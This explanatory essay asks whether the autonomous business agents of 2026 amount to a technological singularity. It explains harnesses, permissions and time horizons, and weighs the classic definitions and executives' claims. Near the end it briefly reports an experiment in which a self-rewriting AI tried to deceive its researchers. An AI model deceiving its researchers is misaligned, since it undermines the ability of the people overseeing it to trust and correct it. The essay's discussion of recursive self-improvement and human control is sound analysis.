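# Do autonomous AI agents in business amount to a technological singularity? How to tell a capability threshold from a marketing claim

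## What AI agents are and what is in dispute

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that takes a goal from a person and works through the steps towards it on its own. In 2026, as the large AI companies began to sell agents to businesses as something close to staff, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said that the technological singularity had arrived. The term loosely means the point where humans can no longer keep up with machines that improve themselves. Critics reply that the executives have never defined the word and that talk of it is speculation or hype, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* A harsher criticism would be that the agents are existing models with a new label.

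### One invoice, step by step

Every agent is built around a model, a neural network that takes in text and images and returns text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it returns, and they stay fixed while people use it. A model can write a reminder about an unpaid bill, but it cannot check whether the client has paid or send the reminder.

The harness makes up for that. It is ordinary software around the model that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop to act in (many research papers call it a scaffold). Suppose a client of a small design studio has not paid an invoice, and the studio's owner gives an agent the goal of collecting overdue money. The harness combines that goal with the studio's standing instructions, notes from earlier jobs and a list of the available tools in one long text, and sends it to the model. The model returns a plan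 to find the overdue invoices, find out why each is late and write to the client. It follows the plan with a tool call, a line in a fixed format that requests a search of the accounting software. The model only writes that line. The harness recognises the format, runs the search, adds the result to the text (one invoice, 19 days late) and runs the model again.

This time the model requests a search of the studio's mailbox and finds an unanswered message from the client asking for a purchase order number on the invoice. Because a reminder would only annoy the client, the model drafts a corrected invoice instead and calls the tool that sends email. The owner has marked that tool as needing consent, so the harness holds the call, shows the owner the draft and sends it only after the owner approves it with a click. A week later, a timer restarts the loop to check whether the money has come in.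 From here on, "agent" means a model that a harness runs in a loop like this one to choose and carry out actions towards a goal.

OpenAI tells a similar story about an early tester who forgot to bill a publication. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent*, the agent noticed that the invoice was missing, prepared one, and submitted it after the tester approved.

According to Kiplinger, agents can use business software in two ways. They can connect directly to an application through technical protocols, or they can work through the screen, where the model interprets the pixels and the agent controls a virtual mouse and keyboard. The screen method lets agents use websites that offer no direct connection.

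Sellers often say that their agents learn on the job. If the weights stay fixed, whatever an agent learns has to be stored in the harness as text and records. kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-сотрудника* (2026) lists four such stores in Google's workplace agent: one for the current task, one for structured knowledge about documents and people, one for procedures (including skills the agent has picked up), and one for its past actions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, says that current systems lack continual learning and compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

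Businesses buy an agent platform, a product that packages models, a harness, permissions and connections to business software. These parts come from different companies more often than buyers might guess from the brand names. Google's agent chooses a model for each job, and kv.by reports that the options include Anthropic's Claude models as well as Google's own. CXM World (2026) reported in June that Microsoft built its agent on OpenClaw, an existing open-source harness. A new platform is therefore weak evidence of a new model, since it may contain an older model with better connections to business software.

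### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do under good test conditions, whether or not anyone lets it. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving, correcting or finishing the work. Observers can easily confuse the two, because a rise in either looks like the system doing more.

OpenAI's agents show that autonomy and capability can change independently. Users sort an agent's possible actions into those it may take alone, those that need manual approval and those it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026). If the studio owner moves "send email" from the approval list to the free list, the agent starts sending corrected invoices overnight with nobody at a desk. The agent has become more autonomous, but its model hasn't changed. If Google puts a stronger model behind its agent and leaves the permissions alone,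 the agent may spot the missing purchase order number in messier correspondence, but it will still stop at the same points.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, treats this separation as a safety principle. At the company's Ignite conference in November, he conceded that models cannot govern their own actions and said that companies must keep the powers they grant to agents separate from the intelligence they supply, according to UA.News' *Microsoft makes Office apps available in Copilot*. Anthropic applies a similar principle in its personal agent, Claude Duet, which may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user approves, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. That rule reflects Anthropic's view of the risk and is not evidence that the underlying model would be bad at moving money.

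Scales of business autonomy can hide the difference. In *The shift from workflow automation to autonomous enterprises*, Gorpynich ranks companies on five levels, from firms where people make every decision with AI help to firms where AI sets its own sub-goals and people act as a board. The levels depend on who decides and who executes, so a company could move up a level by changing its policies. Gorpynich is a technology executive writing in a trade outlet, and his scale doesn't measure anything. Even so, his forecast is modest. He thinks that over the next two to five years firms can realistically go from agents that act alone in narrow areas, with people handling exceptions, to agents that coordinate across departments, but only where data and controls are already strong.

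Duration causes similar confusion. ITWeb (2026) reported that Maureen Costello, a vice-president at Google Cloud, told a conference that agents can now undertake work "lasting from minutes to several days". Those figures are elapsed time, which can include long waits. The studio's agent spent a week on one invoice, nearly all of it waiting, when the job would have taken a bookkeeper perhaps half an hour.

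Researchers prefer the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, regardless of how long it takes the agent. To estimate the time horizon, researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and find the length at which its success rate falls to the chosen level. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours.

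The success rate matters as much as the task length. Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, partly because small errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake will finish a 50-step job about 60% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% one, and even an 80% success rate would be poor for most office work. A person who approves some of the steps will catch some of the mistakes, so an agent's good record with approvals does not show how well it would do without them.

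### The agents of autumn 2026

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all offered new agents by the end of October. The companies that have set out rules for them have roughly the same ones. The agent reads, plans and drafts unattended, and a person approves at least some of the actions that outsiders would notice or that would be hard to undo. These are mostly the sellers' own accounts of how the products should behave.

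Google and Microsoft aim their agents at the workplace. Google's Gemini agent, unveiled in early October, can create temporary sub-agents that work together on a goal over several days, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Google Launches Workplace AI Agent That Acts Like Colleague* notes that Google's earlier agents often answered prompts or ran preset tasks inside a single application. To arrange a meeting, the new agent works out who should attend, checks their calendars and starts the correspondence itself. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, promised the security and governance controls that companies require. At launch the agent was still in closed testing.

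Microsoft introduced its agent Autopilot in June under the name Scout. It renamed the agent in September, as ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Unveils New Copilot With Home, Code And Autopilot Features* (2026) reported, and began opening it to some customers in the United States on 17 November. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」* (2026), during set-up the agent reads the past 30 days of email, meetings, chats and files that its user has access to, without sending or changing anything. It then takes on work that runs for days or weeks. In Microsoft's example, an evaluation of suppliers, it draws up a schedule, plans backwards from the deadline, prepares meetings and follows up with colleagues on progress.

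Users can require Autopilot to ask before important actions, but this is optional. The IT department has firmer controls and can restrict an agent's access or cut it off. Microsoft (2026) stressed in its June announcement that every agent works under its own identity in the company directory rather than a shared, anonymous account, so a firm can trace what each one did. An agent also stops working when it reaches its spending limit, and Mynavi News notes that firms will need people ready to take over.

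OpenAI offers its Dots agents for both work and home use. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, from 29 September, describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything"; each has its own cloud computer and runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model. A Dot with no assignment does read-only background research through the user's connected apps, and cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026) reports that critical steps such as changing an account password always need a person. By December the company had made Dots available on its cheaper Plus plan and switched them on by default for large corporate customers. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its owner bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's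 policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve".

Claude Duet, which Anthropic released in October as a research preview, has the most detailed rules of the five. It checks email and other apps every few hours and briefs its user each morning. Anthropic says it designed Duet to ask before it sends a message, pays, signs or deletes, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). For other actions, an automatic classifier, which is separate software that screens what the agent is about to do, can give approval in place of the user. In the demonstration in Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the agent fills in a health permit form for a new café and waits for the owner to approve the $640 fee. It then reports that it has asked the county for an inspection date, but the demonstration shows no separate approval for that request. Perhaps the owner's consent to the permit covered it, but the example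 suggests that the need for approval depends heavily on what counts as one action. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic also concedes Duet can misjudge urgency.

Meta's Muse, released in September, is mainly a consumer product. The Indian Express cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that it was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. That figure measures demand and is weak evidence of capability or autonomy.

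None of this shows that the safeguards work. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot* says that only use in the field will show how well Microsoft's controls protect against errors, odd behaviour and data leaks. The same is true of the other safeguards.

### Three readings and five questions

People interpret these products in one of three ways. Some think AI has crossed a threshold, so that agents can now do something earlier systems could not do at all, and that the public is finding this out through the autumn's products. Others think the models are much the same and that the interface, the permissions and the publicity have changed. A third group thinks the gains are large and real but continue an existing trend, with no turning point.

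All three accounts fit the product descriptions equally well. An agent might handle the studio's invoice from start to finish because its model is much better, because its harness is better, or because the owner has stopped checking. Five questions can distinguish the accounts.

- Is there a jump? If agents score well above what the earlier trend predicted, the third account is in trouble. A steeper trend is a different finding from a jump, and harder to interpret.
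- Does the gain lie in the model? Researchers can run an old model in a new harness, and a new model in an old one. If the old model does nearly as well once it has the new tools, the second account gains a good deal.
- Can agents run operations unaided? Chasing one invoice is a task. Running a firm's accounts for a quarter, with nobody to notice the mistakes, is an operation, and the grander claims for business agents need the operation.
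- Does AI improve itself? The singularity in its usual sense depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again, with people contributing less and less. An agent could be excellent at invoices and contribute nothing to this.
- Does the economy show it? If firms really can hand over work wholesale, the effects should turn up in output, productivity and employment. They may turn up late, because companies take time to reorganise, so a flat figure today is weaker evidence than it looks.

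## What would count as a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving usable answers. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) gives the example of a black hole, inside which the equations of relativity produce only infinities. Writers on technology borrowed the word for a point beyond which our models of the world no longer hold, and have since defined it by several quite different events. An agent that ran the design studio's accounts for a year without help would nearly meet one of these definitions but would have little bearing on most of the others.

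### Machines more intelligent than people

The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

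Good's argument depends on only one of the machine's abilities, designing AI. A machine that was better than people at this would start the intelligence explosion even if it were hopeless at everything else. Being able to run every office in the country wouldn't be enough if the machine couldn't improve its own design. Good also has to assume that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, which his definition doesn't guarantee.

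In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technological progress accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), combined this with I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas his own singularity required the creation of intelligence greater than ours, after which "our models must be discarded". He compared the change to the difference between animals, which adapt no faster than natural selection allows, and people, who can run through possibilities in their heads. He argued that superhuman minds would outpace us in the same way, and that we would be poorly placed to forecast what they did.

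Vinge also wrote that without superhuman intelligence, and so without a singularity, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That description fits a world in which agents no more intelligent than their users do all the paperwork. He called a human-level mind that runs very fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that it would achieve much compared with strong superhumanity, since a dog's mind running at high speed might never reach a human insight.

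Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent by itself, a large network together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Since two of these combine people with computers, a company of people and agents could count in principle, provided that the combination was more intelligent than any human and not merely cheaper to run.

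Later writers made the speed of the transition part of the definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. On that view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area, is a separate event that comes before the singularity.

### Accelerating change

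The inventor Ray Kurzweil focused less on any single machine. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects this because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Evolution, and technology after it, uses the methods of each stage to build the next, so the pace keeps rising. He expects the process to end in a merger of humans and machines that leaves no distinction between them. According to Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Kurzweil expected human-level machine intelligence by around 2029 and the merger by around 2045.

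Kurzweil illustrates the danger of judging exponential growth by eye with a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. Kurzweil placed the world of 2005 near the "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. This is the weak part of his account, because a plain exponential curve has no knee. It grows by the same factor in every equal interval, and the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on how long a period the chart covers.

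### When growth runs to infinity

Kurzweil conceded that his growth rates would "still be finite". Some modellers mean something stronger, a quantity that goes to infinity by a particular date. A short equation separates the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

Here A is the level of technology (or of machine intelligence, or output), dA/dt is how fast A rises, k sets the general pace, and e, which can be positive, zero or negative, measures how strongly progress feeds back on itself.

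With e = 0, the growth of A is proportional to A. That is exponential growth, like compound interest, and A doubles at regular intervals for ever without reaching infinity. With e below 0, A still rises but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With e above 0, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Solving the equation gives the date at which that period ends, where A₀ is the starting level:

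t* = 1/(k e A₀^e)

In this example, k = 0.1 per year and A₀ = 1. If e = 1, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 10 years, which matches the formula, 1/(0.1 × 1 × 1) = 10. If e = 0, every doubling takes about 6.9 years. The table also includes an S-curve, which starts at almost the same pace as the exponential but flattens as it nears a ceiling of 100.

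| Year | e = −0.5 | e = 0 (exponential) | e = 1 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |

After two years all four values are within about 4% of each other, and any realistic measure of AI progress has a larger error than that. If e is small, even ten years may not be enough to tell the curves apart. With e = 0.1 the curve reaches infinity in year 100, but in year 10 it is at 2.87, only about 5% above an exponential, which never reaches infinity. The S-curve is just as hard to distinguish from the exponential. It is less than 2% below it in year 10, and its yearly gains don't start to shrink until about year 46.

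No physical quantity will follow the e = 1 column to infinity, because machines need energy, cooling and materials, which are all finite. Kendiukhov accepts this in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), where he builds a model of this type and treats infinity as an idealisation. He argues that the date at which the model reaches infinity is still useful, because it marks roughly when the old pattern of growth must give way to another. The equation does not describe the new pattern.

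Kendiukhov's model has two stages. While people design the machines, machine intelligence grows exponentially. Once it equals human intelligence, the machines take over as designers, and growth switches to the e = 1 form. If machine intelligence starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, like processor speed, then in the model it reaches parity in about ten years and infinity 2.2 years later. Kendiukhov offers these figures as an illustration, and they depend heavily on the switch. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the designers' intelligence, intelligence follows a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This growth is extremely fast but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's own data suggest a double exponential, so his singularity is not one in the mathematical sense.

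Kendiukhov separates a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds ours, from a strong one, in which it grows towards infinity in finite time. Slow, steady progress could bring about the weak form. The strong form should give some warning, because on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth is a straight line, the data would keep bending upwards. But intelligence has no agreed unit, and whether the curve bends can depend on the measure. For example, processor speed has no obvious ceiling, whereas a test score can't exceed 100% however able the system becomes.

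The same problem affects pessimistic forecasts. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a stack of S-curves to AI's history, one for each wave of the technology. It concludes that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. Its main data are running totals of well-known AI systems and research papers up to 2023. Those totals measure activity, and a year with fewer notable systems could still produce a far more capable one. The data also stop just before the supposed midpoint, and a curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate until the curve has passed its midpoint.

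Economists can define a singularity without requiring infinite growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) define it as a state in which the world economy no longer needs human input. They argue that as long as some essential task needs people, the supply of people limits growth. If machines can do every essential task, including research, the economy can grow as fast as it can add computers and robots. They estimate this rate at perhaps 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times the historical growth rate of world output. William Nordhaus, whose tests are discussed below, also used the word for a marked acceleration of growth.

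### Altman's gradual singularity

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit", as each new wonder becomes routine and then expected. He wrote that progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". He described the use of AI in AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and said this was different from a system that rewrites its own code without help. By July 2026 he was saying on a podcast that we are now in the singularity.

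Shivam reads the podcast remark as a claim about the word "singularity", which Altman and several of his peers use differently from the people who coined it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity in May. Musk's declaration came in July. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Those feats may show that the systems are very capable, but neither involves a machine designing its successor.

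Since the company heads have not defined the word, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tests the usual definitions in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and finds that none has been met. People can still switch AI off, so it hasn't escaped human control. They have not merged with it through brain implants, and the future has not become impossible to foresee. Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than anyone at everything. Marcus lists ten things that an AI only as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counts at most two that current systems can do. The count is his own, from a list he drew up for a bet, but current systems would fall short of Good's definition even if the count were somewhat off.

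Marcus's tests are weaker against Altman's version, because a process that has only begun needn't have produced any of these results yet. The critics are about half right that Altman changed the meaning of the word. He clearly departs from Good and Vinge, for whom nothing counts until machines surpass us. But the idea of a singularity as accelerating progress is older than either, since Vinge took von Neumann to mean that.

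Fortune (2026) overstates the difference between Altman's gradual change and Kurzweil's "unmistakable break". Kurzweil's curve is also smooth. He wrote that the changes would "appear to rupture" history, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves, and he said in 2005 that the early stages of the transition had already begun. Altman differs mainly in applying the word "singularity" to the approach, whereas Kurzweil kept it for the later period of extreme change. This brings the announcement forward by decades without any new discovery about machines.

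### The organisational singularity

Business writers have moved the word further from its origins. 21st Century Tech's *The Word “Singularity” is Now Being Applied to the AI Business Revolution* describes a newsletter in which Peter Diamandis, co-founder of Singularity University, writes about the "organizational singularity". As the article tells it, one employee supervises 20 agents that do the work of 20 people, and a monthly payroll of $20,000 falls to $400 in subscriptions. The $400 leaves out the supervisor's wages, and the original payroll works out to $1,000 a month per person.

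OpenExO's *Organizational Singularity Summary* (2026) defines the organisational singularity more carefully, as the moment when coordination becomes effectively free and people validate agents' decisions instead of making their own. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because coordinating work inside a company costs less than arranging every task through the market. According to the summary, agents are pushing the costs of searching, deciding and coordinating towards zero.

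This definition usefully lists signs to watch for, including falling valuations of software companies, less hiring of middle managers, and individuals who outperform teams. All three could have other causes. A recession would reduce hiring of managers, and investors might mark down software firms because they expect agents to work well, whether or not the agents do. OpenExO also attributes the change to recursive self-improvement, in which agents "improve themselves continuously". But the summary gives no evidence that agents are building better models, and an agent that only saves notes in its harness is not building a better model.

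Even promoters of the organisational singularity keep people responsible for important decisions. In his August 2026 slides, *The Organizational Singularity*, Salim Ismail says that a named human "always stands behind the consequential decision" and that only routine, reversible choices go to agents. He also had 136 founders and chief executives score their own firms. On average, they gave 6.7 out of 10 for AI's standing in the company but 3.4 for decision autonomy, which 35 of them scored at 1. These are self-ratings by people attending his session, and low scores help sell the $7,500-a-month programme that the slides offer for closing the gap. Even so, the scores weaken the claim that the organisational singularity has already happened.

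### What autonomy in firms could establish

The definitions differ most in what would count against a claim that the singularity has arrived. In the table, "refute" means to disprove that claim under the given definition.

| Definition | What it requires | What could be observed | What would refute it | Does business autonomy bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: intelligence explosion | Machines that surpass people at every intellectual task and design better machines | Successive AI systems designed by AI, each better than the last | AI progress stalls when human researchers step back | Hardly: running a firm is a different skill from designing AI |
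| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | Intelligence above the human level, by any route, and events that defeat prediction | Problems solved that no person or team could solve; careful forecasts failing badly | The best systems stay at or below expert level | Weakly: he names the automation of ever higher jobs as a symptom |
| Kurzweil: merger | Accelerating technology that ends in people and machines becoming one | Common, deep links between brains and computers | People remain plainly distinct from their machines | No |
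| Kendiukhov: strong singularity | Feedback strong enough that e stays above 0 | A lasting upward bend on a logarithmic chart | A line that stays straight or bends down | Only if it speeds up AI progress itself |
| Growiec and Prettner: an economy without human input | Machines able to do every essential task, research included | Output growing several times faster while human work becomes inessential | An essential task that still needs people | Yes, but it is only one part |
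| Altman: gradual singularity | Continued acceleration that proves transformative in retrospect | Dated milestones, such as robots at work in the real world | A long slowdown would refute the forecast; for "it has begun", see below | Yes, as one of many changes |
| OpenExO: organisational singularity | Almost free coordination, with people validating what agents decide | Fewer managers; small teams beating large ones | Firms adopt agents and keep their layers of approval | Yes, it could satisfy this alone |

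Suppose the studio's owner lets her agents handle everything, from quotes and scheduling to invoices, tax and hiring freelancers. She reads a summary on Fridays and almost never overrules them. By OpenExO's definition, the studio has gone through its singularity. If every firm did the same, working life would change enormously, and perhaps most newspaper readers would agree to call it a singularity. Yet people might still be designing all the models, and the models might be no more intelligent than a good office manager. Good's intelligence explosion would not have begun, and the result would be the glut of riches that Vinge described.

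Growiec and Prettner's definition falls in between. Autonomous firms would be a large part of an economy that no longer needed people, but that economy would also have to build its own factories, maintain its power stations and do its own research. A single essential job that machines could not do would hold it back.

The number of autonomous firms is poor evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. Even if there were few, Good's loop could start inside one laboratory while ordinary companies still required a signature for every refund.

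### Can a gradual singularity be refuted?

Critics could say that Altman has defined the singularity so that nothing could count against it, because both dramatic change and a life that still seems normal would fit his definition.

Some of his claims could be proved wrong. He wrote that 2025 had brought agents that do "real cognitive work", that 2026 would likely bring systems able to find novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. The mathematical results that Live Science mentions give the second forecast some support. The third is so hedged that a miss would hardly count against it, and he set no standard for what the robots must do. His more general forecast, that technological progress will keep accelerating, is more definite, because ten years of slowing progress would prove it wrong. A sudden leap would disprove his claim that progress follows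 one smooth curve.

The charge does succeed, however, against the narrower claim that the singularity has already begun. Every point on a smooth exponential curve has a steep stretch ahead of it and a flat one behind, so someone looking at the growth of computing in 1995 could have said what Altman says now. The shape of the curve gives no reason to date the start to 2025 rather than to the first microprocessor, and Altman offers no measurement that would.

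Altman's defenders can answer that people living through great changes seldom recognise them. His own example is the industrial revolution, which 21st Century Tech says took 50 years to transform Europe. He expects today's gradual changes to add up to "something big" when we look back in a few decades. The Week reports that Bostrom makes a similar point with a black hole, where a traveller notices nothing unusual on falling past the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Even Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise the researchers involved, though he thought the consequences might follow within months or days.

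The reply shows that the lack of an obvious break today doesn't prove Altman wrong. But it gives no reason to think he is right, since a traveller nowhere near a black hole also notices nothing unusual. Physicists can calculate the position of a black hole's horizon from its mass, but nobody has proposed an equivalent calculation for AI. Historians can test the claim that there was an industrial revolution against records of output, wages and city populations, which could have shown little change.

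Altman's essay contains the beginnings of such a record. He writes that progress would "obviously be quite different" if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, a tenfold increase in speed. For 2025, he reports that some scientists say they have become two or three times as productive. These are self-reported estimates, but someone could measure the gain properly, and it might be well short of tenfold.

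## The case that the threshold has been crossed

The claim that AI has already crossed a threshold comes mostly from people who run AI companies. It began in an essay on gradual change and, within about a year and a half, became an announcement that superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any person, is here.

### What the executives have said since 2025

In June 2025 Altman said humanity was "past the event horizon" but only "close to" building superintelligence. In January 2026 Musk posted that we had entered the singularity and that 2026 was its year, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In February Altman told a summit in New Delhi that much of the world's intellect could be in data centres by the end of 2028. He asked people to take this forecast seriously but allowed that it might not be exact, according to Евроком's *Сам Алтман* (2026). Hassabis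 made his "foothills" remark in May.

On 25 July, in an episode of the Relentless podcast about starting companies, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Yet he had earlier predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. If he still expects that, he is using "singularity" for a period that begins years before AI surpasses us.

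Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected RSI to speed up Google's work further over the next year. A personal newsletter, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports both remarks.

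Hassabis kept shortening his forecast for AGI. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, and he told the Wall Street Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer", in a profile that also appeared in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In ten months the far end of his range moved from late 2035 to late 2029. Tom's Guide also reports that he admitted some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That is a reason to read "foothills" partly as a call to prepare, though it doesn't make his forecasts wrong.

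Musk made the boldest claim on 22 November: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He named no model and gave no evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Altman sounded milder on 1 December. At a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, he called the rate of change "astonishing" and spoke of a "new renaissance", according to Moore's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026).

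### The Riemann hypothesis

Musk was reacting to news from mathematics that is much better evidence than his post. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that prime numbers lie along the number line as evenly as they possibly could. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Alpöge worked out the general approach and wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

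They had checked the argument in Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof. Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann Hypothesis, so other people had to, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out at the time. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community had confirmed the proof by 25 November.

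The proof supports the threshold case in two ways. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to make events unpredictable, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035 (though Mowshowitz thinks outdated entries made that date too late). People are also struggling to keep up with the result. The machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge concedes that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

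Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, draws a larger conclusion in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. One proof can't establish that, but testability is a useful condition because a lot of office work doesn't meet it. No program can confirm within minutes that a supplier's contract was wise or that a client will come back. The proof is therefore stronger evidence about AI research than about the design studio's agents.

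### Altman's argument, step by step

Altman's essay predates all this, and its argument doesn't depend on any single achievement. It has five steps:

1. Agents already do real cognitive work. His example is programming, which "will never be the same".
2. Researchers use these tools to look for better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware, so AI speeds up AI research. This is his "larval" self-improvement.
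3. AI creates economic value, which pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI.
4. Robots may later build robots. If people make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chips and data centres.
5. People get used to each gain, so living through it all feels "impressive but manageable".

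Altman describes the agents, the research tools and the investment as already under way, while the robots depend on an "if".

The research loop matters most to the older meaning of "singularity", and people are still part of it. They choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. That limits the gain. If the work that only people can do used to take a fifth of a project's time, the project can't go more than five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. To get a decade's research done in a year, as Altman imagines, people's share would have to fall to a tenth or less. Anthropic expects that it could, since Axios reports that the company thinks Claude may soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. (Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to call the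 process "the AI exponential".)

The investment loop has a different weakness. More revenue buys more computing power, but if each improvement costs more than the last, the extra money may only keep progress at its old pace.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the evidence for the first of these loops by asking why scientists' wages haven't risen as much as their productivity, if they are now two or three times as productive. Zvi Mowshowitz put the question to an OpenAI model in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. The answer was that contracts and institutions hold pay down and that wages lag behind new technology by years. That is a fair answer, so wages alone can't show whether scientists have become that much more productive.

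Mowshowitz also doubts that people have got used to AI. He thinks they mostly ignore it, and says even he hasn't found time to work out what the latest models can do. This view is more favorable to the threshold case than Altman's own account. If life looks normal because few people use the available systems, that normality is poor evidence of what the systems can do.

He objects much more strongly to the word "gentle". He argues that people can adapt to a new tool but can't compete, however much they adapt, with something sufficiently more capable than they are. He doesn't see how Altman can expect robots within a few years and unimaginable wonders by 2035, yet still expect most people to live much as before. This is a difficulty for Altman, because if his loops are as strong as he thinks, ordinary life is unlikely to stay manageable, and if it does, the loops may be weak. Fortune (2025)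 also accepted that we might have passed the event horizon but doubted that the singularity would be gentle, after an experiment in which an AI that rewrote its own code tried to deceive its researchers.

### Bostrom's event horizon

Bostrom's black hole comparison explains how we could cross a threshold without noticing. Whoever falls past the event horizon is also "forever separated from the rest of the universe", as he says in The Week. Anyone who uses the phrase "event horizon" about AI, as Altman did in the first line of his essay, is therefore committed to the demanding claim that some change is now irreversible.

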